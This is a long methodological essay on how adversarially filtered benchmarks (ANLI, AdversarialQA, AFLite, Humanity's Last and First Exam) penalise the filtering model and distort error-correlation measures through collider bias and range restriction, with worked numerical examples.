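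Filtering can also remove whole skills from a test. If 150 items in the pool depend on understanding negation, and A handles negation perfectly, filtering removes all 150. C could get all of them wrong without changing its score on the filtered test. Those items are still worth including, because A is the only model known to have the skill and the purpose of the test is to compare A with others. Bowman and Dahl argue that a test of reading comprehension should cover everything that comprehension requires, and that unless something counteracts it, filtering narrows a test to the areas where one model is weak.

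Bowman and Dahl do not object to difficult items. They estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%, while detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, even though both improvements remove a twentieth of the errors. Hard items therefore save a lot of work. Bowman and Dahl would get them through better design and more careful checking of the answers, without letting a model choose the items.

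They do see a place for trying to fool models, in what they call adversarial competitions. Organisers would have people write valid items against each of several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool. Every system would face questions aimed at it, so the disadvantage would not fall on only one. The competitions would be occasional, alongside more frequent testing on ordinary items.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) already reported the kind of figures such a competition would produce. People were paid to write reading-comprehension questions that a model would get wrong. They succeeded 59.4% of the time against BiDAF, an older system, 47.1% against BERT-Large and 44.0% against RoBERTa-Large. The models that were fooled less often also scored higher on ordinary questions. Ranking the models by writing time would instead make BERT the hardest to fool, since a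 batch of up to five questions took an average of 722 seconds against BERT, 686 against RoBERTa and 552 against BiDAF. The organisers of a competition would have to choose a measure in advance and ensure that every system faced equally skilled writers.

Nie and colleagues had a reply to the charge that a filtered test favours models that merely differ from the filtering model. They intended Adversarial NLI (ANLI) as a moving target, with a stronger filtering model for each round. A team that designed its model to differ from one filtering model would gain little once that model was replaced, and a skill left untested in one round could be tested in another. They also argued that their writers had found weaknesses common to a class of models. Writers in the second and third rounds faced a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa on each attempt, yet those groups of copies scored only 19.3% and 20.4%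 on the rounds they had filtered, well below chance.

Their third-round results allow a closer look at this reply. The table gives BERT's and RoBERTa's accuracy on that round after training on different data. For the two lower RoBERTa scores, the training data also included some from a fact-checking dataset, which made almost no difference on its own.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
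| SNLI and MNLI | 28.8% | 22.1% |
| The same, plus ANLI round 1 | 29.3% | 22.0% |
| The same, plus ANLI rounds 1 and 2 | 33.4% | 20.4% (the filtering models) |

The versions of RoBERTa that took no part in filtering this round scored hardly better than those that did. As Nie and colleagues said, the writers had therefore found weaknesses of RoBERTa in general, not quirks of a few copies. But BERT scored higher than RoBERTa in every row, even though RoBERTa leads it by about four points on MNLI's ordinary items. Nie and colleagues therefore rebut the objection that the items catch one particular copy, but not the objection that they single out a family of models. Further rounds change which family is at a disadvantage without removing the disadvantage.

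### Eighteen models as filters

ANLI's three rounds used only two kinds of filtering model, and the rounds also differed in their passages and training data. Phang and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They filtered the same items separately with each of 18 models, from small versions of RoBERTa with about 45 million parameters to a Microsoft DeBERTa model with about 1.5 billion, and then scored all 18 on every filtered set.

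They did this with four previously unfiltered datasets: SNLI, MNLI, and the multiple-choice common-sense tests Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. With 18 filtering models and 18 compared models, each dataset gave 324 pairings.

The filter was AFLite, which removes items whose answers simple classifiers can predict from a model's embeddings. In its original form, the classifiers train on some of the items that they help to filter. Phang and colleagues wanted to filter test items without letting those items influence the filter, so they ran AFLite as usual on the training items. In each round, the 64 classifiers fitted to those items also predicted the answers to the test items, and the procedure removed every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers got right. The original method limits how many items each round can remove. The changed procedure had no such limit for test items, and with most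 filtering models the first round removed more than half of them.

Phang and colleagues trained separate copies of each model to supply the embeddings and to take the test. The embedding copy trained on a tenth of the training items, or on 5,000 of them for the multiple-choice datasets, while the test-taking copy trained on nearly all of them. They repeated both kinds of training three times from different random starting points and averaged the results, so a penalty for the filtering model could not come from a single unusual training run.

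The results support the builders of filtered sets on one point, which is that filtering makes tests harder. The stronger the filtering model, the lower nearly all the compared models scored on all four datasets. Most models score between 80% and 90% on unfiltered MNLI. After filtering with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. Scores on SNLI fell almost as far. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed well above chance even after the strongest filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest that these datasets were harder to begin with, so there were fewer easy items for the simple classifiers to remove.

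The weakest models were an exception, as their scores on three of the datasets rose slightly when the filtering models became stronger. One explanation is that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb, and a weak filtering model keeps the items that break those rules. A strong filtering model gets such items right, so the filter removes them and weak models no longer lose points on them. If so, this is a small case of what Bowman and Dahl feared, in which a test stops covering a skill because the filtering model has mastered it.

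The rankings were much less dependable than the overall fall in scores. The order of the models changed with the filtering model, even after excluding each model's scores on items filtered with that same model. With strong filtering models, the order on MNLI and SNLI bore little resemblance to the order on the full datasets. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, models that were strong on the full dataset still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

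Phang and colleagues then compared each filtering model's rank on the full dataset with its rank on the set it had filtered. All but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, dropped several places, and no model rose. A filter that was equally hard on every model would have left the ranks unchanged.

Noise in near-chance scores could also explain the unstable rankings. After the strongest filtering, all the scores on MNLI and SNLI lay between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 items remained and the 18 models' true accuracies were evenly spread over that range, neighbours in the ranking would differ by about 0.6 points, while each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The order would then change with almost any new selection of items, whichever model did the filtering.

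This reading plausibly explains much of the reshuffling on MNLI and SNLI. It is less convincing for the two multiple-choice datasets, where the order also varied although most scores were far above chance. It also does not explain why models fell on the sets filtered against them. Noise moves models at the top of a ranking down because they cannot rise further, but it should likewise move models near the bottom up, and Phang and colleagues found no model that rose.

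The size of the penalty is harder to judge than its direction, because a fall of several places can reflect a small difference in accuracy. The seven best models are within 1.7 points of one another on the full MNLI dataset, while the best model on Cosmos QA leads the fifth-best by more than nine points. Phang and colleagues report that filtering lowered the filtering model's own accuracy more than that of the other models on average, so the falls are not just an artifact of using ranks. The filters also tended to keep items on which human annotators disagreed, so part of the added difficulty may come from unreliable labels.

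### Questions written to fool one model

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on ANLI and AdversarialQA (collected by Bartolo and colleagues), whose items people had written to fool a live model. They trained the models only on ordinary data, which included no items of this kind.

On ANLI's first round, filtered with BERT-Large, about half of the models scored at chance and the stronger ones did much better. On the second and third rounds, filtered with RoBERTa-Large, nearly all the models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large itself scored markedly below chance on both of those rounds, which noise cannot easily explain. A model that guesses will get about a third of the items right, so one that does consistently worse must be favoring wrong answers. Writers had kept the items that RoBERTa got wrong, and a freshly trained RoBERTa made many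 of the same mistakes.

AdversarialQA allows a cleaner comparison of filtering models because Bartolo and colleagues followed the same procedure with each of three models. A writer read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer in the text. The model then gave its own answer. If that answer's F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the writer's answer, was above 40%, it counted as correct and the writer tried again. "New York City" could therefore count as correct when the writer had marked "New York". Questions the model answered incorrectly went into the dataset, which ended up with 12,000 for each filtering model. Three other people attempted each validation and test question, and it stayed only if at least one of them found the same answer as the writer.

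| Filtering model | Its F1 on ordinary questions | People's F1 on the questions that defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| BERT-Large | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 93.6 | 73.7 |

The last column is good evidence for the builders. No person served as a filter, so the only reason for people to do badly on the questions RoBERTa failed is that those questions are harder or less clear. Bartolo and colleagues also identify one source of the difficulty. The longest phrase that a question shares with its passage averages three words in the ordinary questions, which come from a dataset called SQuAD, and two words in the questions RoBERTa failed. Models often find an answer by matching wording, and questions with less matching wording were harder for all three.

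A training experiment suggests that even BiDAF's failures have much in common with RoBERTa's. Bartolo and colleagues took questions that RoBERTa could not answer after training on SQuAD, then trained it again on questions that one of the filtering models had answered incorrectly. On the questions it had originally failed, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 41.0 after training on those it had failed as a filtering model, and 39.9 after training on those BiDAF had failed. The gap is only about one point, even though BiDAF is a much weaker model with a different design. This shows that RoBERTa learns similar things from the two collections, but not that a test made from either would be equally fair to both models.

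On AdversarialQA, Phang and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern they saw on ANLI. All the models scored lower as the filtering model became stronger, but nearly all kept an F1 above 20, and stronger models still tended to score higher. The filtering model's score seemed to fall slightly more than the others'. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because only two of their 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had been used to filter human-written questions, and neither was among the strongest.

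Across all these experiments, the filtered items are harder for almost every model and hardest for the filtering model. Filtering can therefore produce a difficult test, but the test may not show whether the filtering model is better than its rivals, because the extra penalty on that model may be larger than the difference between them. Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test many models and not to use the filtering model to measure how difficult a filtered set is.

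Readers can follow this advice only if they know which models did the filtering. The description of *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual perception test for models that handle images, does not name the filtering models. Its builders removed items that were too easy for those models, but do not report the threshold or how many items they removed. They acknowledge that the filtering models may overlap with the compared models and that the effect on the rankings is unknown.

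### Chance failures and blind spots

Chance alone can make a filtering model score badly on the items it failed, even if it has no blind spot. Suppose models A and B each fail every item half the time, at random. A attempts 1,000 items once, and the builders keep the 500 or so that it gets wrong. On the recorded answers, A scores zero and B about 50%, which looks like a large difference in ability. If both models attempt the 500 items again, each scores about 50%, because the builders had selected A's unlucky attempts, not items that were harder for it.

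The table compares this case with two others in which the failures are not random. In all three, A and B are equally accurate on the whole candidate pool, and the builders keep the items A got wrong.

| How the models fail | Recorded answers: A | Recorded answers: B | New attempts: A | New attempts: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail every item half the time, at random | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
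| Each always fails half of the items, with only chance overlap | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Both always fail the same half of the items | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The recorded answers are the same in the first two rows, so only new attempts can distinguish them. The improvement in A's score in the first row is called regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme result usually have a less extreme result the next time, because the first was partly luck.

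Real models fall somewhere between these cases, and a short calculation shows what a retest can and cannot remove. Let *a* be A's probability of failing a given item and *b* be B's, and suppose that both average *p* over the candidate pool. An item enters the filtered set with probability *a*. On new attempts, the expected failure rates are then

A: p + Var(a)/p

B: p + Cov(a, b)/p

where Var(a) measures how much A's failure probability varies from item to item, and Cov(a, b) measures how far B's varies along with it. The difference between the two models after a retest is therefore

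(Var(a) − Cov(a, b)) / p.

If A is equally likely to fail every item, both terms are zero and so is the difference. If A has blind spots and B has exactly the same ones, the two terms cancel. A difference remains when particular items are hard for A but not equally hard for B. A retest removes the part of A's disadvantage that comes from bad luck, but not the part that comes from blind spots B doesn't share. The models are equally accurate on the whole pool, so the remaining difference is still misleading as a comparison of their general ability.

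Among the older experiments, BERT-Large's zero on ANLI's first round is weak evidence, because the copy tested was the one used for filtering and would repeat its wrong answers every time. Phang and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared new copies of the models, which amounts to a retest, and the filtering model still lost more than the others. Bad luck in one copy's training cannot explain that, so the penalty probably reflects weaknesses in the underlying model.

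Luck matters more with chat models, because their output is normally generated with some randomness. The size of the effect varies by test. The models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam repeated most of their failures when the builders reran them, whereas GPT-5.5, given 20 attempts at each question, later solved more than half of the Leipzig mathematics questions that it had failed. A builder can reduce the influence of luck by running the filtering model several times and keeping only the items that it fails consistently. But the set then consists more heavily of that model's particular weaknesses, which makes it a worse basis for comparing the model with others.

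### Later models on earlier models' failures

Scores from models that did not exist when the builders chose the items are another way to check whether those items were hard for every model. On Humanity's Last Exam, models outside the filtering panel scored at most a few points higher than the panel in early 2025. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, listed a top score of 55.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Most of that rise must come from better models. The questions were hard for the whole generation of models that failed them, and the best models now answer about half of them correctly.

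A newer test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), applies the same kind of filter to easy questions. It aims to measure how reliably models handle tasks that most people find simple. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The team at Google began with failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them into 23 basic abilities, and wrote new questions for each ability. In May and June 2026, five models attempted each question four times: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A question qualified if at least one model got it wrong at least once.

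This very permissive filter lets in many questions that a model failed only by chance. If each of the five models failed a question 5% of the time, at random, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts. The finished test has 136 families, each with one of these seed questions and three variations, for a total of 544 prompts. Faisal (2026) says in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic.

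Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Under a stricter measure, a model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers all four correctly on each of four attempts, 16 answers in total. The best five passed 85.8% of the families on average, and the weakest of the 18 passed 18.6%.

High single-attempt scores could mean that many of the original failures were slips, or that the newer models had improved. The results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, show that slips do not explain all the errors. Faisal reports that it answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt and passed 92.4% of the families. If its errors were spread evenly over the prompts, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). Its errors must therefore cluster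 in a small number of families.

The same two figures give a rough idea of what would happen if someone filtered this test with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its errors make up 2.2% of its answers. If they all fall in the 7.6% of families that it does not pass, it gets about 29% of the answers in those families wrong. If a builder kept only the prompts that the model missed on one attempt, the recorded answers would show a failure rate of 100%, which could be a great exaggeration. On a second attempt, though, the model would probably still miss at least 29% of those prompts, about 13 times its error rate on the full test.

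Comparisons between companies on this test need some caution. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of the families, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, according to Faisal. The panel that selected the seed questions had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, this panel would tilt the test in OpenAI's favour. The ranking is consistent with such a tilt but does not establish it. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception, and OpenAI's models may be better at it. Scoring the models separately on the seeds that GPT-5.5 had failed and on those that only Google's or Anthropic's models had failed would help to distinguish the two explanations.

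The next version of the test may be biased in a different direction. Google is running a public competition until December 15 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that winning entries should help shape future versions of the test. If entrants mainly look for questions that the leaderboard's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, gets wrong, the new questions will be hardest for that model and any successors that share its weaknesses.

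## What filtering does to measures of shared error

A model predictably scores badly on items that a test builder kept because the model missed them. Measures of shared error seem less vulnerable to filtering because error correlation, error consistency and CAPA all subtract the overlap that two models' accuracies would produce by chance. This subtraction should cancel the effect of filtering if filtering only lowered accuracy.

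The creators of these measures encourage that reading. Geirhos and colleagues presented error consistency as a score "disentangled from accuracy", and Goel and colleagues list adjustment for accuracy as the first requirement that CAPA meets. The fullest argument is in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, which points out that error consistency is a rescaled covariance. For two models A and B,

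error consistency = 2 Cov(A, B) / (1 − expected),

where Cov(A, B) is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂. Accuracy is an average and covariance is not, so either can change while the other stays put.

This is right for any one set of items, but the measure can change from one set to another, because a filter that removes items according to which models answered them correctly changes the covariance as well as the accuracies. The size and direction of the change depend on the filtering rule.

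### One pool, four sets of items

In a hypothetical candidate pool of 1,000 four-option items, models A and B each miss 200. They miss 100 items in common, and on 60 of those they give the same wrong answer.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| A wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A builder could publish the whole pool, only the items that A fails, the items that at least one of the two models fails, or only the items that both fail. The next table gives the usual measures for each choice, all computed from the same recorded answers.

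| | All items | A fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Joint failure rate | 10% | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| Error correlation | 0.375 | undefined | −0.5 | undefined |
| Error consistency | 0.375 | 0 | −0.5 | undefined |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Agreement when both wrong | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The columns all compare the same two models. The joint failure rate rises because the 100 joint failures survive every filter while the total number of items shrinks. The chance-adjusted measures are the misleading ones. A reader relying on error consistency would conclude from the second column alone that A and B fail independently, and from the third alone that each tends to succeed where the other fails. A reader who saw only the third column might even recommend B as an ideal second opinion on A.

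### When the filtering model is one of the pair

On the items that A fails, A's error record is all ones, so its covariance with B's record is zero. The error correlation is undefined because it divides that covariance by A's standard deviation, which is also zero. Error consistency is defined but always zero, because the two records match exactly as often as their accuracies predict. Here the observed and expected rates are both 50%, since the records match only where B is also wrong, which is on half of the items. If B had shared 99% of A's errors, both rates would have been 99% and error consistency would still have been zero.

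Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that error consistency is zero whenever exactly one of two classifiers is always right, and note that the same happens when one is always wrong. They also interpret the measure by supposing that B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of items and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the fraction copied. In the full pool that fraction is 37.5%, which accounts for the overlap. On the items A misses, B would copy the failure 37.5% of the time and fail independently on a fifth of the rest, for a total failure rate of 50%. They show that when accuracies differ, error consistency equals the copied fraction multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch in accuracy. This factor is zero for a model that is always wrong, so error consistency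 is zero however much B copies.

In practice, a filtering model rarely scores exactly zero when rerun. The panel models on Humanity's Last Exam scored between about 3% and 8%. The measures can then be computed, but they are still uninformative. If A answers 5% of a filtered set correctly and B answers 50%, the pair's error consistency can't exceed 0.1, even if A fails every item that B fails. A published figure of 0.08 would look like near-independence even though it was close to the maximum. Geirhos and colleagues required that the compared systems be neither perfect nor at chance, and Klein and colleagues want accuracies to match before the score is taken at face value. Filtering on one of the compared models deliberately breaks both conditions.

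Filtering also leaves fewer items. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency is still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and it is widest for models near the top or bottom of the scale. The filter in this example leaves 200 items and puts A at the bottom.

CAPA survives a little better because it also looks at which wrong answer each model chose. With A always wrong, no agreement on a correct answer remains, and the measure reduces to

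CAPA = q(s − 1/3) / (1 − q/3),

where q is B's error rate on the set and s is the agreement when both are wrong. With q at 50% and s at 60%, this gives 0.16. The sign now depends only on whether the two models choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time. Suppose B failed every item that A failed but picked its wrong answers at random. CAPA would be zero, although the two had every one of A's errors in common. On the items that both models fail, q is 1 and CAPA is just a rescaling of s, which is how the last column arrives at 0.40, the highest figure in its row.

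A supervisor who already uses A may only want to know how often B would catch A's mistakes, and this filter doesn't change that rate. B is right on 100 of A's 200 failures and gives a different wrong answer on another 40, so it disagrees with A on 70% of them. The rate is the same in the pool and in the filtered set because it is calculated only from items that A got wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use a similar measure, coverage, which is the fraction of the better evaluator's errors that a second one exposes by disagreeing. But the rate doesn't show whether B is independent of A, and it can't be compared with the same rate for B and some third model, because the filter did not collect that model's errors in the same way.

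### Items that at least one model missed

The negative correlation in the third column has a short derivation. Let *a* be the share of items that only A misses, *b* the share that only B misses, *c* the share that both miss and *d* the share that neither misses. Then

Cov(A, B) = cd − ab.

In the full pool, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.06. Keeping only items that at least one model missed removes every item both models got right, so *d* is zero and the covariance becomes −ab. This is negative whenever each model makes at least one error that the other doesn't, and it can never be positive. Two models therefore can't show a positive error correlation on such a set, however similar they are.

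Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Berkson's (1946) paper on hospital records, *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. A fourfold table is a two-by-two table like the one above. The ear, nose and throat clinic described earlier is an example, with infections in place of errors. In the filtered test set, an item that A got right can be included only if B got it wrong, and inclusion in the set is the collider.

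For two equally accurate models, the correlation on this set is minus the fraction of each model's errors that the other does not share. A and B share half their errors, which gives −0.5. Two independent models with the same accuracies would share only 40 of their 200 errors each, which gives −0.8. The measure still ranks the more similar pair higher, but zero no longer indicates independence. The value that does depends on the error rate. It is −0.8 for models that err 20% of the time and −0.95 for models that err 5% of the time, and the filtered set alone is not enough to work out which value to use.

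Few real filters are so strict, and less strict ones have weaker effects. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives an invented example of a rheumatology clinic where gout seems to protect patients against rheumatoid arthritis. Unlike the ear, nose and throat clinic, this clinic also treats people who have neither disease. It resembles a test that keeps some items because a third model missed them, even though both models being compared answered them correctly.

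The odds ratio gives a rule for these partial cases. *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations* uses it to ask whether one virus makes another more or less likely, when researchers test only people who turned up with symptoms. For two models it is cd / ab, and it equals 1 when their errors are independent. Filtering multiplies it by

(share of joint failures kept × share of joint successes kept) / (share of A-only failures kept × share of B-only failures kept).

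Filtering makes the errors look less related if this factor is below 1 and more related if it is above 1. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* makes the same point about patients. Two causes of entering a sample become negatively associated if their joint effect is smaller than the product of their separate effects, positively associated if it is larger, and neither if it is equal.

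The rule covers the common case in which the filtering model is related to A. Suppose it misses 80% of the items that A misses and 5% of the items that A gets right, regardless of B. From the 1,000 items it keeps 80 joint failures, 80 items that only A missed, 5 that only B missed and 35 that neither missed. The factor is (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05), or 1, so the odds ratio stays at 7. The joint failure rate, however, rises from 10% to 40%, while the error correlation falls from 0.375 to 0.30 and error consistency falls to 0.22. CAPA falls to 0.24 if the models still choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The odds ratio is therefore more robust than any of the chance-adjusted measures to a filter that depends on one model alone, but even the odds ratio is undefined if the filter keeps no items that A answered correctly.

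### Range restriction

Psychologists knew about this problem, which they call range restriction, long before anyone tested language models. Employers and universities observe later performance only for the people they hired or admitted, and correlations among those people are usually weaker than among all applicants.

In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) simulated several test scores for 1,000 people. Two of the scores, A and B, had a correlation of 0.50. They then kept the top half of the people, using different rules to rank them.

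| Rule for keeping the top half | Correlation of A and B |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 |
| Score on A | 0.33 |
| Score on a third test, correlated with both | 0.42 |
| Sum of A and B | 0.05 |

Selecting on the sum of the scores distorts the correlation by far the most. Someone with a low score on A is admitted only with a very high score on B, so among those admitted, low scores on one test go with high scores on the other. When the true correlation was zero, selecting on the sum produced a correlation of −0.47. In *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) admitted only the top 20% of 1,000 simulated applicants, and the correlation fell from 0.01 to −0.71.

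Sackett and colleagues also analysed real data from 1,787 students who had passed a Belgian admission process for medicine and dentistry. The students' scores in science knowledge and general cognitive ability correlated at only 0.13, strangely low for two tests whose scores are normally correlated. Both tests counted towards the total that decided admission, and about 30% of candidates passed. After correction for selection on that total, the correlation was 0.46.

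Builders of test sets select on a sum whenever they filter items by how many models answered correctly. *ARCH-B*, for instance, kept the questions that at most two of its four filtering models answered correctly. If four independent models each answered half of a pool correctly, then under this rule the errors of any two would have a correlation of −0.18 in the recorded answers to the kept questions.

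The published counts of how many models missed each surviving question allow a rougher calculation for the real test. If the four models were equally accurate, the average correlation between pairs on those questions would be about −0.14. In the full candidate pool, it could have been between −0.05 and 0.41, depending on how many of the discarded questions all four models had answered correctly and how many only three had. The models were surely not equally accurate, so these figures are not estimates of their actual correlations, but the width of the range indicates how much information was lost by discarding questions.

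Psychologists have formulas for undoing range restriction, but they work well only when they match the way selection happened. Sackett and colleagues applied the common formula, which assumes selection on a single score, to the correlation of 0.05 produced by selecting on the sum, and it returned 0.07. The right formula recovered 0.50, but it requires the distribution of the selection variable before selection. Zimmermann and colleagues got close to the true value with several methods, all of which used the rejected applicants' test scores. The equivalent for test items is a record of how the models did on the discarded items. The common formula also divides a score's spread among all applicants by its spread among those admitted, so it can't be used on a set that contains only A's failures, where A's spread is zero. These methods also assume continuous scores with roughly linear relationships,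 so the numbers in the table show the direction of the effect for right-or-wrong records but not its size.

### Asking the models again

Agreement when both wrong stayed at 60% in every column of the 1,000-item example because all three filters keep all 100 joint failures, so each column contains the same 100 pairs of wrong answers. The 60% holds only as long as the researcher reuses the recorded answers used for filtering. If the models answer again, some old joint failures disappear and some new ones arise.

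A hypothetical pool with two kinds of difficult item illustrates the effect. On 40 items, both models always choose the same tempting wrong answer. On about 427 others, each model errs 37.5% of the time, independently of the other, and picks one of the three wrong options at random. Both always answer the remaining 533 correctly. On average, these numbers reproduce the original example, in which each model makes 200 errors, both models miss 100 of the same items, and they give the same wrong answer on 60 of those. The next table gives the expected results when a builder filters on one round of answers and the models then answer again.

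| Fresh attempts on | All items | Items A had failed | Items at least one had failed | Items both had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 10% | 31% | 26% | 48% |
| Error correlation | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0.325 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Agreement when both wrong | 60% | 76% | 68% | 88% |

Every measure now has a value, and the −0.5 has become 0.18. The negative figure came from reusing the answers. With fresh answers, the filtered set can again include items that both models get right. Agreement when both wrong, which was stable before, now rises because the filter keeps all 40 tempting items but only some of the slips, and the models give identical wrong answers on the tempting items. If each model had instead given a different wrong answer on those 40 items, the figure would have dropped. The filter's effect on this measure therefore depends on what kind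 of blind spot the models have, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

Brain researchers had a related dispute over correlations estimated on the same data used to select them. *Selective Correlations* (2014) recalls that the resulting bias became informally known as "voodoo correlations", after the title of a paper on the subject. In its simulations, almost all the correlations that passed a selection threshold were overestimates, and stricter thresholds made the exaggeration worse. The bias has a different direction in the at-least-one-fails set, which selects failed items rather than high correlations, but both biases arise from using the same data to select cases and to measure them.

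Fresh answers are worth having because they remove this double use, but they do not restore the values for the pool. In the table, after filtering on A, error correlation is a third too low and CAPA is slightly too high.

### What agreement is worth after filtering

A supervisor who compares two evaluators' verdicts usually has no answer key and wants to know how far to trust an answer they agree on. In the 1,000-item pool, A is right 80% of the time. A and B give the same answer on 760 items and are right on 700 of those, or 92%. On the 240 items where they disagree, A is right on only 100, or 42%. B's second opinion is therefore useful, even though the two share half their errors.

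On the 200 items that A fails, A and B agree 60 times and are wrong every time, because all of A's answers there are wrong. On the items that at least one model fails, A is right a third of the time but never when B agrees with it. Under either filter, agreement guarantees a wrong answer, although it was good evidence of a correct one before filtering.

| | All items | A fails | At least one fails |
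|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| A is right when B agrees | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| A is right when B disagrees | 42% | 0% | 42% |

The filter has removed all 700 cases in which the models agreed on the correct answer and left all 60 in which they made the same mistake. A supervisor who relied on the filtered set would distrust every matching verdict. If the evaluators' real work resembled the candidate pool, that policy would discard 700 correct answers to avoid 60 wrong ones.

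The same caution applies to any estimate of how often agreed answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues report the share of jointly accepted claims that are false, which reached 37% for some of their model outputs. This figure is useful to an overseer, but it depends partly on the mix of items. It would be 8% in the invented pool and 100% on the items A fails, even though the models behave the same way in both cases.

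### Filtering on a model outside the comparison

All of these distortions arise because the filter depends on the answers of A or a related model. If an outside model C is used as the filter and only A and B are compared, C's failures give no information specific to A, but the items C missed are still more likely to be hard.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied the same issue in software at NASA, where engineers hoped that independently written versions of a program would rarely fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains their key idea that some inputs are harder than others, which makes even independently written versions fail together, like the two evaluators with easy and hard items described earlier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies their model to AI systems that write and check code.

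In a simple example, the candidate pool contains only hard and easy items. Models A, B and C each miss a hard item with probability 0.9 and an easy one with probability 0.05. They fail independently on any given item, so their errors are correlated only through item difficulty. C attempts every item in the pool, the builder keeps the items C misses, and A and B then answer those.

| Hard items in the pool | Hard items after filtering | Joint failure of A and B, before and after | Error correlation, before and after |
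|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 1% → 13% | 0.13 → 0.64 |
| 5% | 49% | 4% → 40% | 0.41 → 0.73 |
| 15% | 76% | 12% → 62% | 0.63 → 0.62 |
| 20% | 82% | 16% → 66% | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| 50% | 95% | 41% → 77% | 0.72 → 0.29 |

Filtering always raises the joint failure rate because it makes the set harder, but the error correlation can rise, stay level or fall. With 20% hard items, the correlation falls, which would suggest that A and B had become less alike, while their joint failure rate quadruples. Switching to error consistency would not help, because it equals the correlation here, where A and B are equally accurate.

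The direction changes because the error correlation again comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard items. If *h* is the share of hard items, the covariance is

h(1 − h) × 0.85²,

where 0.85 is the gap between the two failure probabilities. This is largest when half the items are hard. C misses hard items 18 times as often as easy ones, so the filter multiplies the odds that an item is hard by 18. A pool with 1% hard items goes from almost uniform to properly mixed. The covariance rises from 0.007 to 0.094, while the variance of each model's record grows much less, from 0.055 to 0.148. A pool with 20% hard items is already well mixed, and filtering carries it past the halfway point until easy items are the rare ones. The covariance slips from 0.116 to 0.107, the variance rises from 0.172 to 0.190, and the correlation falls.

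The correlation, which accounts for the change in variance, peaks at about 0.73, when 42% of the items are hard. Filtering on C raises it if fewer than about 15% of the candidate items are hard and lowers it if more are. These thresholds are for the probabilities 0.9 and 0.05 and would change with other values. More generally, a filter raises the correlation when it makes difficulty more varied and lowers it when it makes difficulty more uniform.

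Psychologists call the fall range restriction. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, call the rise range enhancement, in which the selected group varies more than the population it came from. They regard it as unusual among job applicants and students, and give the example of studies that compare extreme groups and leave out the middle. It may be much more common among test items. Builders filter because current models already answer nearly every item in the pool correctly, and enhancement happens when a pool has very few hard items.

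Cohen's kappa, the statistic on which error consistency rests, can be low even when two raters usually agree, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 53 of 60 eyes, both saying yes for 52 and no for one. Their kappa was 0.18. Rearranging the data so that the 53 matching verdicts were 27 yes and 26 no raised it to 0.77. A pool of test items that both models nearly always answer correctly is like the first case, and filtering moves it towards the second.

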